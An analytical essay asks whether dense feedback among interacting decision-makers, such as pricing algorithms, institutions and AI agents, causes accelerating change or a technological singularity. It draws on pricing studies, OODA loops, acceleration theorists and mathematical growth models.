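# Whether dense feedback among interacting decision-makers causes accelerating change

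## What is claimed, and the ideas needed to test it

Many observers think technological and social change is speeding up, and one proposed explanation is feedback among decision-makers. People, firms, governments and now software react to one another. On this account, as they grow more numerous and better connected, each reaction sets off further reactions sooner than before, and the pace of change rises. Some futurists and systems theorists conclude that this makes a technological singularity more likely, meaning a point at which technological change becomes too fast or too strange for present understanding. The argument tends to conflate four things that don't always occur together: more events, faster reactions, growing capability, and growth without limit in finite time.

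### A price cut and what follows it

Suppose an online shop cuts the price of a box of allergy tablets. Rivals' software reads the new price from the shop's website and reprices the same box. Margins shrink, someone pressures the manufacturer, and the manufacturer changes its terms. The first shop now has to decide again, in a market that its own price cut helped change.

Parts of this chain can be measured. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked hourly prices of allergy drugs at five large American online retailers from April 2018 to October 2019. Two of the retailers could change a price within the hour, one repriced daily, and two repriced weekly. To separate reactions from ordinary price changes, Brown and MacKay compared weeks when a weekly retailer changed a product's price with weeks when it could have changed the price but didn't. In the 72 hours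 after a weekly retailer changed a price, the fastest rival made about 0.8 extra changes to the same product, on top of the usual 5.7. The second fastest made about 0.3 extra, on top of the usual 0.9. The daily retailer showed no detectable response.

The suppliers' part is harder to see from outside. In an antitrust suit against Amazon, the California Attorney General alleges that when Amazon and a competitor match each other's price cuts, one of them agrees, through a shared supplier, to raise its price again. No court has yet ruled on this. The case is due for trial in January 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon’s Alleged Price-Fixing Targets Walmart, Home Depot* (2026).

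### Decision loops

Each retailer in this story repeats a decision loop in which it observes, decides, acts, and then observes the result. The best-known account of such loops comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, who divided the loop into four parts: observe, orient, decide and act (OODA). Orienting means interpreting the observations in light of what the agent already believes.

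In the foreword to Brown and Osinga's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025), an edition of Boyd's lectures, Grant Hammond says Boyd is widely misread as advising people to go round the loop faster than the opponent. In his slides, which appear in Air University's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd wrote that a platoon has a short loop and a theatre command a long one, because a loop takes longer when there are more events to consider. His remedy was to let junior commanders act at their own quick rhythm within a slower overall plan. Denser interaction gives every agent more events to consider, so on Boyd's account it should lengthen loops unless somebody reorganises the work.

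Loops interlock when one agent's action is part of what another agent observes. They also nest. Rao, in *The Use and Misuse of the OODA Loop*, points out that a decision-maker at one level is a crowd of contending decision-makers at the level below, whether it is a company or a person choosing between the gym and a bag of chips. Interaction density is how many other agents' decisions each agent's decision affects, and how often. An action that others can see adds to density only if it affects their decisions. In the allergy market, all five retailers posted their prices publicly, but a change at one of the weekly retailers affected the decisions of only two of its four rivals, at most about once a week. Density has probably risen in online retail, because small sellers can now also use the pricing tools described in Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* to respond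 to rivals' prices automatically.

### Feedback

Feedback occurs when an agent's decisions come back to affect that agent. Negative feedback shrinks a disturbance. For example, when a room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the heating and the room warms up. Positive feedback enlarges a disturbance. In *The Second Cybernetics*, Maruyama (1963) complained that cybernetics, the study of control and self-regulation, had focused mostly on negative feedback and neglected causal loops that amplify deviations. Both kinds can operate in one market. Price-matching is positive feedback because one price cut leads to another. The supplier arrangement that California alleges would act as negative feedback on the same prices by stopping their fall.

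Positive feedback can also level off. If a one-dollar price change leads rivals to change their prices by 50 cents, and that leads to a further change of 25 cents, and so on, the changes add up to two dollars. The change becomes runaway only if each round is at least as large as the last.

*Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes a case that did produce runaway growth. Two sellers on Amazon were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work of developmental biology. Once a day, the first seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's. The second seller's software then set its own price at 1.270589 times the first's. Together, these adjustments raised both prices by about 27 per cent each round, doubling them roughly every three days. At that rate, 51 rounds are enough to raise a price from $135 to the peak of $23.7 million.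 The day after the peak, somebody evidently noticed, and the price of the cheaper copy dropped to $106.23.

In Rao's terms, the two programs ran loops without the orientation step. Such loops are easy to run and work well until something unusual happens. The programs interacted every day with clear positive feedback between them, but the book didn't improve and nobody learned any more biology.

### Four kinds of growth

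The book's price grew exponentially, by the same percentage each round. Whether change accelerates, and whether it could reach a mathematical singularity, depends on the type of growth. The rows below show the differences in numbers, each starting at 1.

| Kind of change | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast but steady (add 10) | 1 | 11 | 21 | 31 | 41 | 51 | 61 |
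| Exponential (double) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Super-exponential (multiply by 2, then 3, then 4 …) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 |
| Singular (each doubling takes half as long as the last) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | infinite |

The top row grows fast but does not accelerate, because it adds ten every period. Exponential growth accelerates in the sense that the amount added keeps rising, although the percentage growth rate stays constant. Here it takes six periods to overtake the top row. In super-exponential growth the percentage rate also rises, here from 100 to 200 to 300 and on without limit, so the series eventually passes every exponential. Its value is still finite on any given date.

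Singular growth has no such value after a certain date. The bottom row shows hyperbolic growth, the best-known case. The first doubling takes three periods, the second one and a half, and the third three-quarters, so infinitely many doublings fit in before period 6. Yet up to period 4 this process grows the least of the four, and someone who measured them all over only the first three periods would judge it the slowest. The only warning would be its growth rate rising from 20 to 25 to 33 per cent.

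Faster reactions alone don't move a process from one row to another. If the two booksellers had repriced every hour instead of every day, the 51 rounds would have taken about two days instead of seven weeks, but the growth would still have been exponential. The important question is whether the generation time, which is the time one trip round the feedback loop takes, keeps shrinking. Shortening it once only makes the exponential steeper. With the same multiplication per round, the price would become infinite on a finite date only if the rounds kept shortening fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite span, such as a day, then half a day, then a quarter, with no shortest possible round.

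No physical process can accelerate forever, but a model with a singularity can still be useful. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg compares such models to theories of gravity, which also produce infinities at certain points. Physicists take these infinities to mark where the theory stops applying. Likewise, a growth model that fits the past and reaches infinity in some future year may be a fair description until shortly before that year, when something the model leaves out becomes dominant.

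### What "singularity" means

Sandberg counts nine meanings of "technological singularity" in the literature. Only one, infinite progress in finite time, requires singular growth, and few people, if any, find it plausible. The objection that nothing real becomes infinite, which some critics use to dismiss the whole idea, applies only to that meaning.

Most uses of the word "singularity" fall into three groups. Ray Kurzweil and others use it to mean accelerating change itself, with exponential or super-exponential growth in technology driving change in the economy and society. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist whose 1993 essay popularized the term, also used it to mean a prediction horizon, beyond which people can't foresee events from present knowledge. The third group builds on the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that machines better than people at designing machines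 would set off an intelligence explosion, with each generation designing a more capable successor.

Some of the less common meanings of "singularity" that Sandberg lists are closer to the argument from interacting decision-makers. One is a phase transition, in which society reorganises into a different kind of society, such as a tightly integrated global whole. Another is what he calls a complexity disaster, in which interconnection raises both the payoffs and the instability until a crisis ends the existing pattern of growth. A third is the midpoint of an S-shaped curve, where change stops accelerating and starts to slow.

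These meanings call for different evidence, and a finding that supports one may count against another. A chain of market crashes among tightly coupled trading programs would fit the complexity disaster fairly well but would be poor evidence for an intelligence explosion. A prediction horizon can arise without growth. Sandberg describes a model by Hamacher in which supply and demand adjust to each other in turn. For some settings the price moves chaotically, so a tiny error about today's price eventually ruins the forecast, even though nothing in the market becomes more capable.

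### The claim in four steps

With these distinctions in place, the argument breaks into four steps:

1. Denser interaction makes each decision trigger more further decisions.
2. Denser interaction shortens the decision loops.
3. The extra activity adds up to greater capability and does not cancel out.
4. The process continues long enough to produce a singularity.

None of the later steps follows from the earlier ones.

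The natural measure for step 1 is the branching ratio, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. Adding up responses can overstate it. A price change by the slow retailer leads to about 1.1 extra changes by the two fast retailers in three days, but some of those may be the fast retailers' responses to each other. The total therefore doesn't show that the branching ratio is above 1, the level above which a chain can sustain itself. Step 1 also concerns what happens as density rises, and an agent that watches a hundred rivals may respond less to each of them than an agent that watches two. Time-stamped records of trades, posts and price changes bear directly on this step, as do mathematical models of cascades.

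Boyd's observation about commanders is one reason to doubt step 2, and Brown and MacKay give another. In their model, a firm gains by repricing either more often or less often than its rival, so competition leaves the two at different speeds instead of driving both to the fastest speed available. Their data are consistent with this, since the weekly retailers were still repricing on Sundays while a rival repriced hourly. Experiments on groups can show whether adding members or connections speeds up decisions or slows them down. Fast markets show how short a loop can get once software runs all of it, but not whether density shortened it.

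The argument depends mostly on step 3, and records of activity provide almost no evidence about it. Brown and MacKay estimate that the retailers' pricing technology raised average prices by 5 per cent and profits by 10 per cent, compared with a market in which all five set prices simultaneously, while consumers' gains from buying fell by 4 per cent. The retailers' reactions to one another therefore moved money from shoppers to shops. They could instead have had a better effect, such as matching supply to demand more closely, so testing step 3 requires measuring results rather than counting reactions. For the larger claim, the relevant results include output per person, inventions, scientific findings and the abilities of AI systems. The evidence comes from the long record of population, cities and science, from experiments that score how well groups solve problems, and from measurements inside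 companies that use AI to build better AI.

Step 4 concerns how long the acceleration lasts, and the duration required depends on which singularity is meant. A prediction horizon might arrive after a modest burst of change. An intelligence explosion needs improvement to keep feeding further improvement over many rounds, and infinite progress needs feedback that keeps strengthening until the date of the singularity. A short run of data can't settle any of this, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential and the early part of a singular one looks almost flat. Long historical series help because they show earlier accelerations that ended. Old forecasts that named a year also help, though a missed date is stronger evidence against the forecaster's timing than against the mechanism.

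## The argument from interacting agents to a singularity

Several writers have argued from interacting agents to accelerating change, and a few of them go on to a singularity. The fullest version comes from Francis Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, a paper of 2007. Heylighen is a systems theorist in Brussels who thinks the Internet is turning humanity into a "global brain". His argument runs roughly as follows:

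1. Competition favours whoever achieves more with less, so friction keeps falling. By friction he means whatever matter, energy, time or information goes to waste between a cause and its effect.
2. With less friction, the effects of an action travel further, and each agent affects more of the others.
3. Agents leave traces of their work in a medium they share, such as a footpath or the Internet, and other agents build on those traces.
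4. A better medium speeds up innovation, and some of the innovations improve the medium.
5. Innovation therefore accelerates towards a singularity, after which humanity and its technology work as a single, more intelligent system.

### Longer chains of cause and effect

Heylighen illustrates friction with a row of billiard balls. Each ball loses some energy when it strikes the next, so a good hit may move a dozen hard, smooth balls but only one or two soft ones. Gossip similarly soon loses most of its details as it passes from a neighbour to his aunt, her friend and the friend's hairdresser, whereas a forwarded email arrives intact and can spread for as long as people forward it.

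This is a reason to think that later decisions each trigger more decisions than earlier ones did. If each event has a 90 per cent chance of triggering one more, a chain averages ten events. At 99 per cent it averages a hundred, so a small drop in friction can lengthen chains a great deal. But in a row of billiard balls, each ball moves only one other, so even without friction the branching ratio never gets above 1.

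Heylighen tries to get around this by arguing that information, unlike energy, can multiply without limit. For example, one person can forward an email to ten others. But he concedes that the time people have to read it doesn't multiply. He writes that a discovery published online could change the world's outlook within days, but will more probably be buried under less relevant material.

Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *A World of Views*, treat this shortage of attention as a central danger. They also picture society as one large organism, and they state the feedback argument in its simplest form. Agents who receive more information produce more events in response, and those events are information for other agents. They add that agents can process only so much, and that once events outpace this capacity, the whole system becomes blind and exposed to shocks.

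At that limit, the loop either slows or continues, depending on how the agents behave, but neither outcome makes anyone more capable. If each message prompts two more when people read everything, it prompts only one on average when they have time to read half of what arrives, and the exchange dies out when they have time for a quarter. So the loop slows when agents ignore the messages they have no time to read. It continues past the limit only when they react without interpreting, as the two booksellers' programs did. Veitas and Weinbaum give the example of traders who sell because a price has dipped, which makes it dip further.

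They argue that capability grows through a different feedback loop. People who understand their surroundings better can change them more, and they then need a better understanding to deal with the changed surroundings. Farming began with basic knowledge of plants and animals. It let people settle, and settlements brought problems of storage, waste and trade among strangers, which people had to learn to solve.

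Veitas and Weinbaum think this loop is now in trouble because the world is changing faster than people's models of it. When everything affects everything else, a modeller can't safely leave anything out. Past patterns stop predicting the future. Sampling also fails for quantities like wealth or online influence. You can estimate the tallest person's height fairly well from the heights of a thousand people, but you can learn almost nothing about the richest person's wealth from a thousand bank balances. Policies based on bad models then destabilise the world further.

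They see three possible futures: collapse, a forcible attempt to control progress, or abundance with expanding intelligence. They say they don't know whether a singularity will ever happen. To reach the third future, they recommend a patchwork of communities with different worldviews, each dealing mainly with its own members, so that failed experiments stay local while successes spread. This is an odd recommendation if density itself produces progress, because the groups would interact less than they would in a fully connected world.

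### When activity adds up

Heylighen has a better account of how uncoordinated activity could produce something useful. An animal crossing a field flattens the grass, others follow because the going is easier, and eventually there is a path that none of them meant to build. Biologists call this stigmergy, cooperation through traces left in a shared environment. Heylighen finds it on the web, where people who link to a page help Google rank it for everyone else. Wikipedia's editors go further and create something new. Most have never met, but each revises what earlier ones left, and the good passages tend to survive.

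In cases like these, activity accumulates because the traces last, later agents can improve on them, and something sorts the better traces from the worse. The price war over the book about flies had none of these features. Each price replaced the last and left nothing to build on. The sorting can also go wrong. A trail can attract traffic because it already has traffic, even if it is not the best route.

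Heylighen acknowledges that connection also leads to conflict. Ants undo the burrow that a rabbit digs beside their nest, and two cars that reach a narrow crossing together can block each other completely. He argues that conflict wastes effort, so agents gradually give up actions that others resist and keep those that others support. Over time this produces institutions, in the broad sense of shared rules and ways of enforcing them, such as a priority rule that gets both cars through the crossing.

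This reply explains why institutions should improve but not how quickly. Heylighen himself says the Internet grew too fast for efficient institutions to develop, which led to information overload and cybercrime. Connection could outrun institutions again, and acceleration makes that more likely. Agents also don't always settle on rules that suit everybody. Sellers can reduce friction among themselves by shifting the cost to outsiders, as in the allergy-drug market, where the retailers' pricing technology raised their profits at their customers' expense.

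Heylighen gets from faster innovation to a singularity by borrowing a model of world population in which more people make more inventions, and more inventions let the earth support more people. (Heinz von Foerster had argued in 1960 that people who communicate form a coalition against nature, so larger populations grow faster.) The model produces hyperbolic growth, but population stopped following that curve in the 1960s, as families became smaller. Heylighen suggests that the same feedback now raises people's health, education and abilities instead of their numbers.

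That may be true, but he grants that "human potential" is hard to quantify. He replaces a countable quantity, which stopped following the predicted curve, with one that nobody has measured well enough to check the forecast. He predicts the transition for around 2040, but cares less about the date than the transition itself.

### Faster reactions

Heylighen estimates that information travels about 100 billion times faster than it did 200 years ago. He compares a 10,000-byte letter that takes a courier a month to deliver, or 0.03 bits per second, with fibre-optic cables that carry billions of bits per second. This is a measure of channel capacity, but the speed of a decision loop depends on delay. Two correspondents who each take a day to decide, and whose letters take a month to arrive, need about 62 days for one round. Instant delivery cuts this to two days, which is about thirty times faster,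 and any further speedup has to come from faster decisions.

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa similarly argues in *What Is Social Acceleration?* that data can travel at the speed of light, but nobody can generate them at that speed. Rosa separates three kinds of acceleration that other writers treat as one. In technical acceleration, people deliberately speed up transport, communication or production. Social change accelerates when past experience of, for example, work or family life goes out of date sooner. The pace of life rises when people fit more into each day.

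Faster reactions don't logically imply more events. If trains become twice as fast and people travel as far as before, they spend half as much time travelling and life becomes more leisurely. They have less free time only if they travel more than twice as far. If they travel three times as far, for example, they spend 50% more time travelling than they used to.

People often spend the time they save. Rosa cites a 1975 American survey of 2,406 people, in which owners of washing machines spent four minutes more at home each day than people without them. He concludes that owners used the time saved to do more, although families with more laundry may have been more likely to buy a machine.

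Rosa thinks modern societies have joined the three kinds of acceleration into a circle. New techniques change how people work and live. As conditions change faster, people fear falling behind and pack more into the day. This leaves them short of time, so they look for faster techniques. Carrigan (2014) explains in *Social Acceleration* that Rosa also thinks forces outside the circle started it and keep driving it. LSE's *Book Review* (2013) sums up the economic force in Benjamin Franklin's phrase "Time is money". On this account, feedback loops shorten because delay costs money, whether or not people affect more of each other's decisions.

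Density can even lengthen feedback loops. When more people drive at once, each drives more slowly, and Rosa notes that average traffic speeds in American city centres had been falling for years. Fast processes also have to wait for slow ones when the two must be coordinated.

Rosa and Heylighen differ most over institutions. Heylighen expects interaction to produce the rules it needs. Rosa argues that modern acceleration depended on institutions that stayed stable, such as law, politics and regular working hours, because people make long-term investments only when they can rely on the future. Further acceleration might weaken these institutions and slow the economy. Neither measures how fast institutions form or decay, so the disagreement remains open.

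Radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television took 13 to reach as many people, and the Internet took four. Rosa doesn't accept this as proof that society is speeding up, because sociologists have no agreed measure of social change. Reaching 50 million people also became easier as the world's population grew.

His account doesn't end in a singularity. La Vie des idées (2011) quotes him on the shift from movement that people felt had a direction to movement without one, which feels like standing still even though everything keeps changing. Such a society would have more events and faster reactions without becoming more capable. His account also may not apply far beyond the societies he studied. Torres (2026), in *Theorizing Social Acceleration*, describes acceleration theory as a diagnosis of the present age, not a general theory of society.

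### Acceleration without a crowd

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) makes the best-known argument for accelerating change, though it barely mentions interaction. It starts from the fact that people use each generation of tools to make the next. Kurzweil recalls elsewhere that people made the first computers with pencil, paper, screwdrivers and wire, whereas engineers now design computers with computers. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in improving it, and when one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. Kurzweil concludes that progress grows "double exponentially", meaning that its growth rate itself rises exponentially.

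Kurzweil's main evidence is the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. It doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Growth is super-exponential for as long as its doubling time keeps shrinking. But his most famous prediction, that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001, requires only exponential growth, since a rate of progress that doubles every decade would give roughly that total. He says explicitly that growth rates stay finite and that the singularity looks like a break only to people with today's minds.

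The argument depends mostly on new methods replacing exhausted ones. Kurzweil can point to five successive kinds of computing machinery, but other technologies have not had such a run of replacements. Jets were travelling at about 600 miles an hour by 1965, according to figures Carrigan takes from Rosa, and the only faster airliners to enter service have since been retired.

Kurzweil's argument involves interaction only when investors and firms respond to a promising technology. If each machine sped up the design of the next, his law of accelerating returns could hold even among engineers who shared their results only once a year.

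The intelligence explosion that I. J. Good predicted requires even less interaction between agents. It starts with a single machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one on its own.

The word "better" does not specify how much better each machine is than the last, or how soon it arrives. If the first successor is 10 per cent better, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent and so on, the machines improve forever but never become more than about 21 per cent better than the original. An explosion requires each improvement to make the next one sufficiently large or quick. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, therefore treats Good's argument as a question about how fast intelligence grows when a machine reinvests it in producing more.

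Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, also considered superhuman minds central to a singularity. Without them, he thought, there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Such a glut is close to the overload that Veitas and Weinbaum fear, but by Vinge's definition it would not be a singularity.

Good's and Heylighen's routes to a singularity also lead to different predictions about isolation. Good's machine could go on improving if it were cut off from everyone else, while Heylighen's innovators would lose the medium that made them productive. If one machine improved itself in isolation, a singularity might well follow, but it would not be evidence that dense interaction causes one.

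### A social intelligence explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject Good's picture of a single ascending mind as almost certainly wrong. All three belong to a Google research team on the foundations of intelligence. They argue that:

1. Earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation and not from better individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate for longer than any member's lifetime.
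2. AI continues the series. Language models learn from the record of human communication, and AI agents can now copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results.
3. If AI follows the earlier pattern, the next leap will come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents.

They also cite their own experiment, in which AI models seemed to reason by debating internally, so even a single machine might be a small society.

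The table sets these six accounts against the four steps of the argument.

| Account | 1. Decisions trigger more decisions | 2. Loops get shorter | 3. Activity adds up to capability | 4. It lasts until a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heylighen | Argued from falling friction | Argued from better technology | Argued from shared traces and institutions | Assumed, by extending a population model |
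| Veitas and Weinbaum | Argued, up to a limit | Assumed | Argued for the past, doubtful now | Left open |
| Rosa | Only where activity outgrows speed | Argued from economic pressure | Doubted | Not claimed |
| Kurzweil | Not needed | Argued from better tools | Argued from better tools | Assumed: new methods replace old ones |
| Good | Not needed | Not addressed | Argued: better designers make better machines | Assumed |
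| Evans and colleagues | Assumed | Not addressed | Argued from history | Not addressed |

None of these writers shows that density itself shortens decision loops. Heylighen comes closest. He thinks competition rewards anyone who gets the same result in less time and forces the rest to speed up, but the slower retailers in the allergy-drug market didn't.

### From "intelligence is social" to "more interaction means acceleration"

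Evans and colleagues give good reasons to think that intelligence depends on social organisation. It doesn't follow that more interaction produces more intelligence, and several of their examples suggest otherwise. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts took part in a system that held more information than he did, partly because written records let people coordinate without meeting. A courtroom works because its rules restrict who may speak, when, and about what.

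More agents don't necessarily mean denser interaction. If 200 billion AI agents joined eight billion people, there would be nearly 700 times as many possible pairs. But if each participant still affected the decisions of only twenty others, as often as before, interaction density wouldn't change. And if people had to approve what their agents did, they could become the slowest part of every feedback loop.

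A higher level of intelligence is also different from a rising rate of improvement. A society of a trillion agents could become ten times as good at solving problems as today's society, perhaps quickly, and then stop improving. Improvement accelerates only if each gain in intelligence speeds up the next. Heylighen's account includes this link, because innovations improve the medium that produces further innovations. Evans and colleagues describe agents that create more agents to solve a hard problem and dissolve them once they have solved it, but they don't argue that each round makes the next one faster or more productive.

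Their history is also selective. It lists the leaps but omits dense, well-connected societies that made none, so it can't show how often density leads to a leap. Leaps may also lead to density. In Veitas and Weinbaum's account of farming, new knowledge came first and denser settlements followed. The earliest item in the list, the link between primate intelligence and group size, even counts against the claim about individual brains. For this link, Evans and colleagues cite Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which holds that life in larger groups favoured animals with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain. If Dunbar is right, social life led to better individual brains.

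The inference would be much stronger if interaction reliably produced the necessary organisation, as Heylighen expects. Evans and colleagues don't seem to count on that. They want people to put as much effort into building institutions for AI agents as into building the agents, with some AI systems auditing others and humans keeping roles throughout. That advice makes sense only if a trillion agents could interact intensively and still organise themselves badly.

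## When a feedback loop accelerates: growth models

Each gain in technology can help people make the next one, but growth speeds up only if this help is strong enough. Growth models usually express its strength in one equation:

rate of change of A = k × A^r

A is whatever grows, such as the level of technology, and k sets the overall pace. The power r describes how strongly A feeds its own growth. If r is 0, A grows by the same amount each year, however large it gets. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the amount it adds each year, so its percentage growth rate stays the same and growth is exponential. If r is 2, doubling A quadruples that amount, so the percentage growth rate doubles.

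The table shows what this does to successive doublings when the first one takes a year.

| r | Length of the first four doublings, in years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 | Slower than exponential |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Exponential |
| 1.1 | 1, 0.93, 0.87, 0.81 | Infinite after 14.9 years |
| 1.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 | Infinite after 3.4 years |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Infinite after 2 years |

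When r is between 0 and 1, A increases by more each year, but its percentage growth rate falls. For any r above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so A reaches infinity in a finite time.

Bringing r closer to 1 delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it. The roboticist Hans Moravec calculated when it occurs in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). If k is 1, A starts at 1 and r is 1 + 1/n, then A becomes infinite at time n, which is 1 for r = 2, 10 for r = 1.1 and 100 for r = 1.01. But A has already grown by a factor of 2^n halfway to that time, which is about a thousand for r = 1.1 and about 10^30 for r = 1.01. A process with r barely above 1 would reach some physical limit long before its singularity.

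Some growth theorists accept only r = 1, because a higher value makes knowledge infinite on some future date and a lower value means it started from nothing on some past date. Sandberg replies that a growth model can be useful even if it doesn't hold for all time.

### Two processes that speed each other up

A value of r above 1 can come from two processes that would never be singular on their own. The best-known example is the population model that Heylighen borrowed for his forecast. Korotayev (2005), in *A Compact Macromodel of World System Evolution*, reduced it to two lines, with N for world population and K for technology:

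- rate of change of N = a × (bK − N) × N
- rate of change of K = c × N × K

The term bK is the number of people the earth can support with current technology. Population grows until it reaches this limit. Technology grows by a percentage that depends on how many people there are to invent things. Population would level off if technology stayed constant, while technology would grow exponentially if population did.

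When both change and population stays close to its ceiling, N is roughly bK. Substituting bK for N in the second line gives technology a rate of change of bc × K², which is proportional to the square of its current level, so r is 2.

Korotayev and Malkov (2012), in *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth*, explain the square with round numbers. Suppose population rises from 10 million to 100 million. Technology must have improved about tenfold, because it now supports ten times as many people. There are also ten times as many potential inventors, so technology's percentage growth rate is ten times higher. Since both the level of technology and its percentage growth rate are ten times higher, technology's yearly gain is a hundred times larger.

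Korotayev's simulation starts in 1650 with 545 million people. With his constants, technology improves by 0.28 per cent a year at that population, by 0.51 per cent at one billion and by 1.5 per cent at three billion. If population stayed exactly at its ceiling, it would double in 179 years, again in the next 89 and again in the next 45, and would become infinite around 2007. Korotayev ends the simulation in 1962, about when real population growth began to diverge from the curve.

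Once families get smaller, population no longer rises with the ceiling. If it settles at a constant number, the second equation gives only exponential growth in technology. Heylighen's forecast therefore depends on his suggestion that rising human abilities have replaced population growth, because without some such replacement his model has no singularity.

Interaction enters the model only through the sharing of inventions. Korotayev imagines a world population that quadruples but lives in four regions with no contact. People make four times as many inventions, but each region gets only its own, so technology in each grows no faster than before. It would grow faster only if the regions shared their inventions.

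This supports the idea that connection can accelerate progress, but the connection can be very slow. Ironworking took a few centuries to spread from the Atlantic to the Pacific, and Korotayev counts that as enough for most of humanity to form one system. The model has no variable for how often people react to one another. It follows an earlier model by the economist Michael Kremer, which assumes that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are. Once all regions share their inventions, growth in the model accelerates because there are more people, and denser contact would have no effect.

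Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, show that the same thing can happen under much weaker assumptions. They link technology (A) and labour (L), which stands for population:

- rate of change of A = e × L^g × A^θ
- rate of change of L = f × L × A^(1−α)

Here e, f and g are positive and α lies between 0 and 1. If θ is below 1, technology grows more slowly than exponentially when the workforce is fixed. The workforce grows exponentially when technology is fixed. When both vary, they become infinite on the same date. In one worked case, with g and θ equal to 1 and α equal to 1/4, doubling the workforce doubles technology's percentage growth rate, and multiplying technology by 16 multiplies the workforce's growth rate by eight. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*,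 had earlier found a similar effect with population, capital, research and technology.

The result holds even when θ is far below 1 because better technology can raise population growth without limit in these equations. In reality, there is a limit to how fast people can have children. Sandberg describes a version by the physicist Sergey Kapitza that keeps the square law but includes this limit, and it has no singularity. Hüsler and Sornette don't present their equations as a faithful model of an economy, or expect anything real to become infinite.

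Each process must also raise the other's percentage growth rate, as it does in these models. If each only adds to the other in proportion to its own size, the pair grows exponentially, as the prices of the book about flies did. The same is true of input-output models, which list how much every industry buys from every other. Sandberg notes that if all the industries reinvest everything they make, the whole economy grows exponentially. Adding more links between industries may change the growth rate, but growth remains exponential.

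### Duplicated effort and harder ideas

Korotayev's equations have no term for two familiar problems. Researchers duplicate each other's work, and people tend to find the easy ideas first. The economist Charles Jones added both in 1995. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes Jones's equation like this:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

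L is now the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and measures how much adding researchers helps once some of them duplicate work or spend time coordinating. The exponent β is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, so technology can't even grow exponentially. Jones attributes the exponential growth we see to exponential growth in the number of researchers.

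AI could change this by turning better technology directly into more researchers. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and A measures how efficiently they use their computers. If A doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research, so L rises in proportion to A and the power of A becomes 1 + λ − β. The percentage growth rate rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

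For example, suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Each time A doubles, the extra researchers raise its percentage growth rate by 52 per cent, and the harder ideas then cut it by 24 per cent. The net increase is 15 per cent, which is enough for a singularity. If the two values are swapped, the growth rate falls by 13 per cent with each doubling, even though machines do all the work and every improvement gives them more capacity. Finding out which case applies to AI research requires measuring λ and β. Ord also points out that the equation describes an explosion of labour, not of intelligence, since it only adds more researchers of the same kind.

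The argument from interacting decision-makers is partly about λ. Better-connected researchers should duplicate less work and build more on each other's results, which would raise λ. But a larger network also needs more coordination, which would lower it. Jones caps λ at 1, so doubling the number of researchers at most doubles what they produce.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, took the opposite view in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He thought that two scientists working separately produce about twice as much as one, but that two who communicate very well produce far more. He expected the largest gains inside a single big machine, because its parts could share everything in detail without putting it into words. This amounts to a λ above 1. He gave no figures for it, and experiments on groups are a better guide than either man's assumption.

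### What a larger community is worth

Kurzweil has proposed a view between these two. In a 2003 discussion with Moravec and Vinge, which Sandberg quotes, he said that doubling the number of Internet users wouldn't double the Internet's value to him. He thought its value to each user grows only as the logarithm of the number of users, so the total value for n users is n × log n. Metcalfe's formula gives a much larger value, n², which is roughly proportional to the number of possible pairs of users.

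Applied to research, the idea is that each researcher gains a little from a larger community. If the community grows from a thousand researchers to a million, the base-10 logarithm of its size goes from 3 to 6, so each researcher becomes twice as productive. If the researchers' work adds to their own number, A, as it could with AI, then A grows at a rate of k × A × log A.

This growth is super-exponential but never singular. Each doubling of A adds the same step to its percentage growth rate, which goes from 1 unit to 2, 3, 4 and so on. Successive doublings therefore take roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 as long as the first. These fractions have no finite sum, so A never reaches infinity in a finite time. With A², the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, which add up to 2. Even a slightly stronger community effect would make the growth singular. If productivity rose as the square of the logarithm,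 the nth doubling would take roughly 1/n² as long as the first, and those fractions have a finite sum.

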